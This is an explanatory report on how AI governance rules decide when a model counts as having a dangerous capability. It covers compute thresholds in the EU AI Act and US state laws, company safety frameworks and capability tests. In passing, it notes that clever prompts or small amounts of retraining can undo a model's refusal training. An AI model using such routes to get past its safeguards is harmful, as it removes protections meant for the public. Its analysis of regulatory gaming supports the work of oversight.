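# When an AI capability counts as existing for governance triggers

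## Capability triggers and the stages at which they can fire

A capability trigger is a rule that imposes a duty once an AI model counts as having a certain capability. The duty might be to test the model, guard it against theft, report on it to a government or keep it off the market. Nobody can inspect a capability directly, so each rule needs a trigger event, an observable fact like a test result or a release that counts as showing the model has the capability. Laws, company policies and export rules use quite different events, and the choice of event largely determines when the duty starts and how easily a company can avoid it.

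The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) in a stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities" (*Article 51*, AI Act Service Desk). The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to levels of dangerous ability, the highest of which is Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers do not yet know about) across many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that an unreleased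 model, Astra, had performed well enough in tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

That conclusion was a determination, the formal decision by a company or an authority that a model has met a threshold. A determination can come after the evidence, here by 25 days, so a rule has to specify whether the evidence or the determination starts the duty, and who decides. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and the company's leadership makes the final decisions, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can place a model in the stricter class with or without an alert from its scientific panel.

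### Three families of rules

A threshold is the level of compute, capability or use at which a duty begins. Compute thresholds, like the one in the AI Act, set that level as a number of computing operations. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy tying safeguards to capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, found that these frameworks most commonly use capability thresholds. Export controls are government rules that require a licence to transfer certain items to certain foreign buyers. For AI, the items can include chips, model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) and remote access to a model. The threshold in an export control often describes the item, such as the speed of a chip, and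 the capability has to be inferred from it.

The families of triggers overlap. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, uses a compute threshold to identify "frontier developers" and requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that defines their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### The stages of a model's life

A trigger can fire at any of seven stages, and the trigger events differ in who is able to observe them.

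| Stage | Trigger event | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A compute budget for a training run, or a forecast of what the model will be able to do | The developer |
| In training | The running total of compute passes a line, or an unfinished model does well on an early test | The developer; for compute, perhaps the data centre's operator |
| Tested | A score or an expert judgement reaches a capability threshold | The developer and any outside tester with access |
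| Used internally | Staff put the model to real work | The developer's staff |
| Announced | The developer states, in public or under a contract, that the capability exists | Everyone, or the parties to the contract |
| Released | Outsiders get access | Everyone |
| Widely used | The number of users passes a line | Whoever hosts the model; for freely downloadable models, perhaps nobody |

Existing rules already attach duties to most of these stages. California's SB 53 counts the compute that a developer "intends to use", so plans matter, but only once training has begun. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model at its lower level, High, and during development for a model at Critical, whatever the plans for release. California requires large developers to send a state office summaries of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from internal deployment, meaning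 the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. California also requires a public report when a developer deploys a model to third parties. The corresponding term in EU law is "placing on the market", which means first making a model available on the Union market. The AI Act also has a threshold for wide use. Under Annex XIII, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market at 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

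The stages are less strictly ordered than a table suggests. OpenAI announced Astra's possible capability before it had finished testing, made its determination later, and released the model on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). A developer can also retrain a released model, which sends it through the earlier stages again.

As a model moves from training to deployment, the evidence about it improves, but fewer useful duties remain to impose on its developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls the point when a quantity can first be measured its "determination time". A developer can estimate compute before training, but can test a model only once it exists and can observe its effects on the public only after deployment. If a company learns only after release that a rule covers it, regulators can hardly require it to have handled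 its training data carefully. But *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act (Mishcon de Reya), acknowledges that people may better understand a model's full range of capabilities after it reaches the market.

### What it is for a model to have a capability

All of these events stand in for the statement "this model has capability X". That statement is not a plain fact, because a language model's success at a task depends on the wording of the prompt, the method of choosing each next word, and the tools and software around the model. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) treat these as background conditions, comparable to the lighting in a room where an expert examines vases for forgeries. Bad light may spoil the expert's performance, but the expert still has the skill. Elicitation is the effort to find the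 conditions that bring out a model's best performance, through prompting, tools or further training.

Whether a model meets a capability threshold also depends on how much money and how many attempts it is allowed. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 1% of independent tries. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for 100 tries and 95% for 300. An attacker who can see at once whether an attack has worked needs only one success, so at an assumed $10 a try, $3,000 buys about a 95% chance of breaking in. But the allowance cannot be unlimited. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. With enough tries it would produce any text, including working attack code, but it would still have no real skill. If a threshold does not state a budget of money and attempts, it is unclear which models meet it.

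Harding and Sharadin's own proposal is, roughly, that a model can do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The fuller version requires some set of background conditions under which, across a range of test questions, the model's output reliably succeeds at X whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of that output. They don't assume that the model has a mind or a will. They suggest a behavioural check for "trying", in which the output should change when the tester changes something relevant to X and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" passes if it gives 58 when 23 becomes 24, and still gives 57 when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything fails, even though its first answer was correct.

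The condition excludes successes that come from luck or memory, a real problem given evidence that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had largely memorised one standard test of cause and effect. It also stops refusals from counting as inability, which is probably more important for governance. Developers commonly train models on human preferences so that they decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly lowers how often a model tries, and leaves its chance of success when it does try about the same; cleverly written prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. A definition based on observed performance alone can mistake refusal for inability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) equates a capability with a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. This is a sensible guard against reading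 too much into one failure, which may come from ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the answer, but a model that refused every dangerous request would still fail consistently.

The conditional account has a difficulty of its own, which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. If training worked perfectly, no prompt could ever get the model to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would want to call it unable. Harding and Sharadin offer a repair from the literature on human abilities, which requires that the model have some action practically available that would typically lead to X if the model attempted it. This gives the intuitive verdict, but a regulator must then decide what counts as available, and to whom. A customer who can only type prompts may have no way to reach the capability, while a thief with the weights can retrain the model and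 perhaps recover it. Harding and Sharadin would count the retrained version as a new model, though they accept that if retraining succeeds and takes few resources, this is indirect evidence about the old one. A rule about theft should take that evidence into account.

### Capability, evidence and danger

Policies tend to conflate what a model can do, what anyone has shown about it, and how much harm could follow given who can use it. Article 51 of the EU AI Act combines all three by treating an amount of compute as evidence of "high impact capabilities" and classifying models with those capabilities as having "systemic risk". The recital defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models on record. On a literal reading, a model could stop meeting the definition because its competitors had improved, even though it could do just as much damage as before.

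The evidence, the capability and the danger are easier to tell apart in the Astra case. The phrase "cannot rule out", used in August, described the state of the evidence. The September determination concerned the capability, which OpenAI said the model had "with the right tools and access". In the same September post, OpenAI said it planned to give the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first. This measure affects the danger, because it limits how many people can use those functions for an attack while leaving the weights unchanged. Harding and Sharadin similarly argue that a perfect filter on a model's outputs would remove its ability as deployed but leave its general ability intact. It seems to follow that duties to protect the weights should depend on the general ability, since someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter, and that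 duties about customers' misuse should depend on the ability as deployed.

Danger also depends on facts outside the model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list the number, skill and willingness of malicious actors, and how well prepared society is. Similarly, the California statute's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from information that people could already get in much the same form from public sources other than AI models.

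### Firing too late and firing for nothing

A trigger fires too late if a model has the capability before the duty begins, and in the extreme case it never fires. It fires unnecessarily if the duty falls on a model that lacks the capability. The Frontier Model Forum notes that compute thresholds can lead to both errors because they can miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large, harmless ones. A bill analysis for the California State Assembly quotes a warning about the same dilemma: early measures based on thin evidence may prove unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared".

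The right balance between firing unnecessarily and firing late depends on the duty being triggered. An unnecessary report is a small burden, but an unnecessary ban on release could cost a company a great deal. A late report is usually still useful, whereas security measures that arrive late cannot recover stolen weights. When OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out", it accepted a higher chance of firing unnecessarily to reduce the chance of firing late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the monitoring it added as a precaution at about 20% of compute.

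The events that are easiest to check are usually not the ones that best track danger. Koessler and colleagues describe compute as a proxy for capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for risk. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, but risk is what people care about. Both proxies are incomplete, because compute figures leave out gains in the efficiency of training methods and capability scores leave out the attackers and the defences. Ease of checking also depends on who is checking. A developer can work out its own training compute, but an outsider may need a data centre's records to confirm the figure. A capability test is harder to design, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders may be able to reproduce its results.

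A simple observable line also invites gaming, in which a company that has the capability acts to prevent or delay the trigger event. It might stop a training run just under the compute line, postpone a test, or keep a strong model in-house where the duty begins only at release. The California statute prevents one form of gaming by counting the compute used in later fine-tuning toward the total. Self-assessment allows another form. Bommasani and colleagues cite an AI policy in New York that let regulated firms decide for themselves whether they were in scope, which led to widespread "null compliance". A company can also change the threshold in a voluntary policy it wrote itself. Constantin reported on 18 August, between OpenAI's warning about Astra and its determination, that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. This is not evidence of gaming, since experience with a new model is a good reason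 to revise a policy, but outsiders would have trouble distinguishing a justified revision from gaming.

### Risk thresholds and the capability thresholds derived from them

If the concern is danger, a rule could limit it directly. Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a risk threshold and define it by the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI risk threshold might cap the increase in the yearly chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage.

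They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first sets the tolerable risk, then builds a risk model that maps the routes from a capability to the harm, and then looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. For example, suppose the limit is a rise of 0.1 percentage points a year in the chance of a certain attack, and 50 groups have the motive, access and intention to try it. If the AI model raises each group's chance of success by a small amount *u*, the total rise is roughly 50*u*, so the capability threshold should be set where *u* reaches 0.002 percentage points. If access controls leave only five such groups, the tolerable *u* is ten times as large.

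Limits on risk depend on estimates, which are weak because AI has nothing like aviation's long record of failures and because a company that must stay under a limit has an incentive to produce low numbers. Koessler and colleagues would therefore have companies rely primarily on capability thresholds for now and use risk estimates to help set them. They also fault companies for asking mostly whether a capability could cause great harm and too rarely how likely that harm is, which can make thresholds stricter than the risk warrants. A threshold can also become too lax without any change in the model or its test scores, for example when it was set for five groups with access and a wider release brings in fifty.

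## Training compute as an advance stand-in for capability

Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for capability mainly because a developer can know the figure before the model exists. Belfield (2024) concedes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulating specific capabilities would be more direct, but by the time a government learns of them, the model may have done harm or a thief may have copied it. Large training runs also need a lot of hardware and power (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), so a government has some chance of noticing an undeclared one.

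### Estimating the figure

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute (C) is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, because the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

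Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's training compute was nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and well under the 10²⁶ threshold that California and New York use. To reach 10²⁶ with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens.

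The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so for these N should be the number of parameters used per token.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for this model on Nvidia's H100 chip, at roughly 40% of peak speed. With a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, that gives about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, some 16% more than the formula gives. The difference doesn't matter for a model this far from any threshold, but it could determine whether a model close to a threshold crosses it.

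### The EU procedure

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models use two training-compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower one, treating more than 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose. The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market under its own name) must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

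According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, as of 27 July 2026, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Because companies allocate computing resources before a large training run starts, the Commission expects them to estimate the total beforehand and notify it if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total during and after training. If these rules had applied when Meta was planning Llama 3.1 405B, the two weeks would have started when Meta set the training budget, long before anyone could test the model.

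Under the Commission's guidelines, the test is whether a company is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold. That is open to dispute when a company budgets 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP but keeps the option of a longer run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, proposes that notice be due when the company commits resources to pre-training, the long first stage that builds a model's general abilities. It also calls for clearer guidance on how certain a company must be that it will cross the threshold.

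The notice can be due before the other duties. Those begin when the model actually meets the threshold, according to the European Commission's published answers on the guidelines. Based on the figures above, Llama 3.1 405B would have met the threshold about a quarter of the way through its training.

With the notice, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission asks for evidence about capabilities, such as test scores, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. It does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify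 the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ compute line as belonging to the stricter class, using criteria that include the number of users. The extra duties then begin only when the Commission informs the provider, who must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. If a model crossed the line and its provider did not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate it. In that case the duties date back to the crossing, and the provider may be fined, so the provider gains no legal advantage from staying silent if the Commission finds out.

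The main change in 2026 was to enforcement. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, revised many parts of the Act but not the procedure for powerful models, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which contains no amendments between Articles 50 and 56. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

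The 10²⁵ threshold has not changed, although several governments and experts want a higher one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pushed for an increase to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026 the Commission had a review of the threshold on its list of priorities for the year but had postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The Commission can legally change the threshold, but no formula requires it to do so as training runs grow.

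### The laws that use 10²⁶

| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | What crossing it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10²³ | Indicates that a model is general-purpose | Applies; not binding on courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | Creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Makes the company a frontier developer | In force since January 2026 |
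| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Brings large developers under safety and reporting duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Can bring duties to assess and reduce risk | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Required reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

California's law counts intended compute once training has begun, so a company that plans to use 3 × 10²⁶ operations is covered on the first day of training, when it has used almost no compute. The EU notice can be due even earlier, because the duty to notify arises once a company knows that its model will cross the threshold. However, most of California's duties depend on later events, such as release or internal use, so early coverage has less effect than the definition suggests.

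New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill covered models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. South Korea's act leaves the threshold to a government decree, which is easier to revise than a statute. The decree sets it at 10²⁶ operations.

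Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, made 10²⁶ operations a common reference point. It required developers to report training runs above that size, and set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered computing clusters with fast internal networking that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can administer compute reporting, but nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to evade the requirement.

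### Ways around the count

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent". The student can acquire much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the compute. The European Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the parent, but count the compute used to generate training data that the developer keeps private, including data it later throws away.

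Suppose a company uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best trillion, and includes them in a 15-trillion-token training set for an 8-billion-parameter student model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this step uses 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the student uses another 7.2 × 10²³. The total, 8.8 × 10²⁴, is just under the EU threshold, though training Llama itself took almost four times the threshold. If the company kept every generated token, it would need to generate only one trillion, and the total would fall to about 1.5 × 10²⁴.

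Another part of the guidelines limits this route for a company that distils its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. So a small version of a provider's own flagship probably stays in the stricter class. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, goes further and interprets the guidelines as carrying the original model's compute over to the distilled one. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the explicit exclusion of the parent's training. The exclusion matters most when a company trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model, because the new model is separate and has its own compute count. New York's bill, as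 passed in June 2025, explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

A developer can also shift compute from training to answering, by having the model reason at length before replying or produce many answers and pick the best. For a model with 405 billion parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations and a 100,000-token answer takes a hundred times as many, while the training total stays the same. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability which needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ if the model can use a lot of compute on each answer. That ratio is an illustration, not a measurement. Neither the EU's compute count nor the revoked US order covers answer-time compute, and California's definition counts only training and later changes to the model.

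EU rules partly address this problem in two ways. If a developer trains a model on the model's own long answers, the compute used to generate them counts toward the training total, provided the data stays private. The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, whatever its training total. But customers partly control how much compute a model uses to answer. A customer who builds software that calls a model thousands of times may get results that the provider never saw in testing and that no one could have predicted from a training compute figure.

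Splitting training into several runs does little to keep a single company's model under the compute threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that merges the weights of two models must add their training compute together, so two runs of 6 × 10²⁴ make a model of 1.2 × 10²⁵. The same rule applies when a provider starts a new run from existing weights. Later training also counts, as it does in California, which matters because developers now put a good deal of compute into reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. If pre-training took 9 × 10²⁴ and reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the provider must notify the Commission.

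Splitting the work between unconnected companies is harder to catch. The European Commission regards a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. It treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of significance. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and company B, acting independently, adds 2.9 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold. But A's model was below the threshold and B used less than a third of A's compute, so neither is clearly required to give notice. The Commission could still decide that B had changed the model significantly, since the one-third test is only indicative. If B had been working on A's behalf, its compute would have counted as A's.

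Under the one-third test, a company that modifies Llama 3.1 405B could use up to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU threshold, without becoming a provider. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the limit for a model in the stricter class at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A modifier of a very large model therefore gets a higher limit if the original developer has published its training compute. A modifier that exceeds the limit on such a model becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must itself notify the Commission.

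The Commission chose a relative test because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model, and it admits that few modifications today use a third of the original compute. The test can miss dangerous modifications that use little compute. Retraining a model to undo its refusals, for example, might take far less than 1% of the original compute.

### Favourable accounting and who checks it

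A company near a threshold also has some freedom in how it estimates its compute. In the EU it may choose its own method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A provider could in good faith report 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Some tolerance is unavoidable if companies must estimate before training, but it makes the threshold less exact than it looks.

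The list of exclusions gives providers more room to lower their count. They need not count compute for safety testing, for exploratory research whose only product is what the staff learned, or for training the separate "reward models" that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. They may also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. In the distillation example above, publishing the generated text would remove 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the count and leave only the 7.2 × 10²³ spent on the student. Few companies would give valuable training data to competitors just to avoid a notice, but one that already planned to publish it would get the reduction without giving up anything more. The Commission counts every operation equally, so providers cannot reduce the total by using low-precision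 arithmetic, which is faster and cheaper.

All these figures come from the developers. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check that reported compute was accurate or that companies had disclosed every relevant run. Cloud companies already keep billing records of how many chips a customer used and for how long, which would help in many cases. These records would not show work done on a developer's own machines or spread over several cloud companies. Chips with tamper-resistant counters could do better, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough.

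The Commission can now demand documents that may expose a false figure, but it has to know which company to ask. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several civil-society groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including compute. A common argument for using compute is that outsiders can in principle verify it, but at present regulators mostly rely on the figures developers report.

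### How well compute predicts capability

Among models built in a similar way at about the same time, more compute generally means more capability. This also holds when the difference in compute is very large. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, and it is clearly more capable. Compute is a less reliable stand-in when a rule uses it to compare models from different companies or different years.

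DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows how misleading such comparisons can be. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B and a third of the EU threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Llama scored 88.6%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.2% and Llama 73.8%. Part of DeepSeek-V3's strength in reasoning came from distillation, in which DeepSeek trained it on the outputs of another DeepSeek model.

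Even within one company, a model trained with less compute can be more capable. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier and was weaker on most tests. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI shifting its effort from pre-training to later training, which at that stage gave more improvement per unit of compute.

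These cases show that a model trained with ten times as much compute as another, the difference between the EU and California thresholds, is not always the more capable one. The cases were selected, though, and do not show that compute is useless as a predictor. Ansari concludes that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. *The Limits of Thresholds*, from the AI developer Cohere, makes a similar case and separates the gap between compute and capability from the gap between capability and risk. Cohere has a commercial interest in how governments set these thresholds, but the DeepSeek figures support its point about compute and capability.

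Better training methods also make it hard to say whether a fixed compute threshold should rise or fall. If the concern is absolute danger, the threshold should fall over time, because a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP can eventually do what once took 10²⁵. But the EU's definition is relative to the most advanced models, and according to Ansari, the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, which means a tenfold increase in about 20 months. Under that definition, the threshold should rise, or it will cover many models that are nowhere near the frontier. Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶, along with periodic reviews, as Ansari reports. A higher threshold would spare companies with middling models a lot of paperwork, but it would also exempt models more capable than those the Act's drafters had in mind in 2023. The dispute over the number is partly about whether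 the Act is meant to track absolute danger or capability relative to the most advanced models.

Defenders of compute thresholds usually stop short of claiming that compute measures danger. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the most suitable metric available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. It correlates with capability and risk, and regulators can have the figure early. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and says it may change its approach. Even Ansari, who wants rules for the compute a model uses to answer, would keep training thresholds as a first screen.

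Compute works tolerably well as a screen for large models if crossing the threshold immediately triggers only a notice and a chance to object. In the EU, the full duties also apply while the Commission considers the objection, so it matters where the threshold is set. Small, efficient models are harder to cover because they enter the stricter class only if the Commission designates them, and it needs evidence about a model to do so. The 60-expert scientific panel that can send the Commission alerts had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026.

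## Test results as proof that a capability is present

A test examines the model itself, so it can catch the small, efficient models that a compute threshold misses. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that most of the companies compare test results with their capability thresholds. But companies infer a dangerous capability from safer and easier tasks instead of testing, for example, whether a student can build a working biological weapon with a chatbot's help. This inference takes a good deal of judgement.

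### From threat model to determination

OpenAI follows the usual steps for biological weapons, beginning with a threat model that describes who might cause a certain harm, by what route, and what an AI model would add. It divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from the idea to the release, and derives its thresholds from the threat model. An AI model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 allowed. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole production cycle without human intervention. Because the High threshold uses 2021 as its baseline, it does not rise as other AI models improve, unlike the threshold in the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities.

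OpenAI uses proxy tests that check, among other things, whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work and use tools to order materials online. For its automated tests, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score which suggests that the model may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, then reviews the scores. If they stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude without further study that the capability is absent. A high score does not have to settle the question, because the group judges all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts, an outside evaluation or a laboratory study. It sends its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership.

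Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives the warning step more prominence. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm in a way the company has identified. The April 2026 version added lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas, for risks that are significant but less severe. For each critical level, Google sets an "alert threshold", based on test scores, expert opinion or both, which a model should reach before the critical level. When a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one of its critical cyber levels, but not the level itself.

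Some thresholds depend much more on expert judgment than others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy them. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model meets it if a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes, could use it in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. There are perhaps a few hundred such specialists. A tester can compare a model's answers with a specialist's, but someone still has to judge whether the model could replace that specialist through a whole project. Anthropic says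 it cannot yet specify in any detail which tests will decide such questions. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the final assessment.

Even good tests can also miss the danger if the threshold is badly chosen. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes the High level for cybersecurity as vague and dependent on "automating" attacks. It argues that a model might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it could automate anything.

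The timing of the tests also matters. Google makes a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities that could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets assessment points over a model's whole life. Signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run lighter tests at "trigger points" that each company chooses and justifies, such as a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a change in who has access. They must make a full assessment at least before placing the model on the market, and again if something seriously undermines their reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. A worrying result from a lighter test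 during training can bring the full assessment forward.

### How test design decides the result

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of its attempts, and a company treats the capability as present if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the company would conclude that the capability is present about 65% of the time. A company that required at least five successes would reach that conclusion in about one of every 600 ten-attempt tests.

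The table gives the chance that a model meets each of four rules at different true success rates, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Rule for treating the capability as present | Model succeeds 3% of the time | 10% of the time | 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 10 | 26% | 65% | 89% |
| At least 5 successes in 10 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% |
| At least 10 successes in 100 | 0.1% | 55% | 99.8% |
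| At least 5 successes in 100 | 18% | 98% | over 99.9% |

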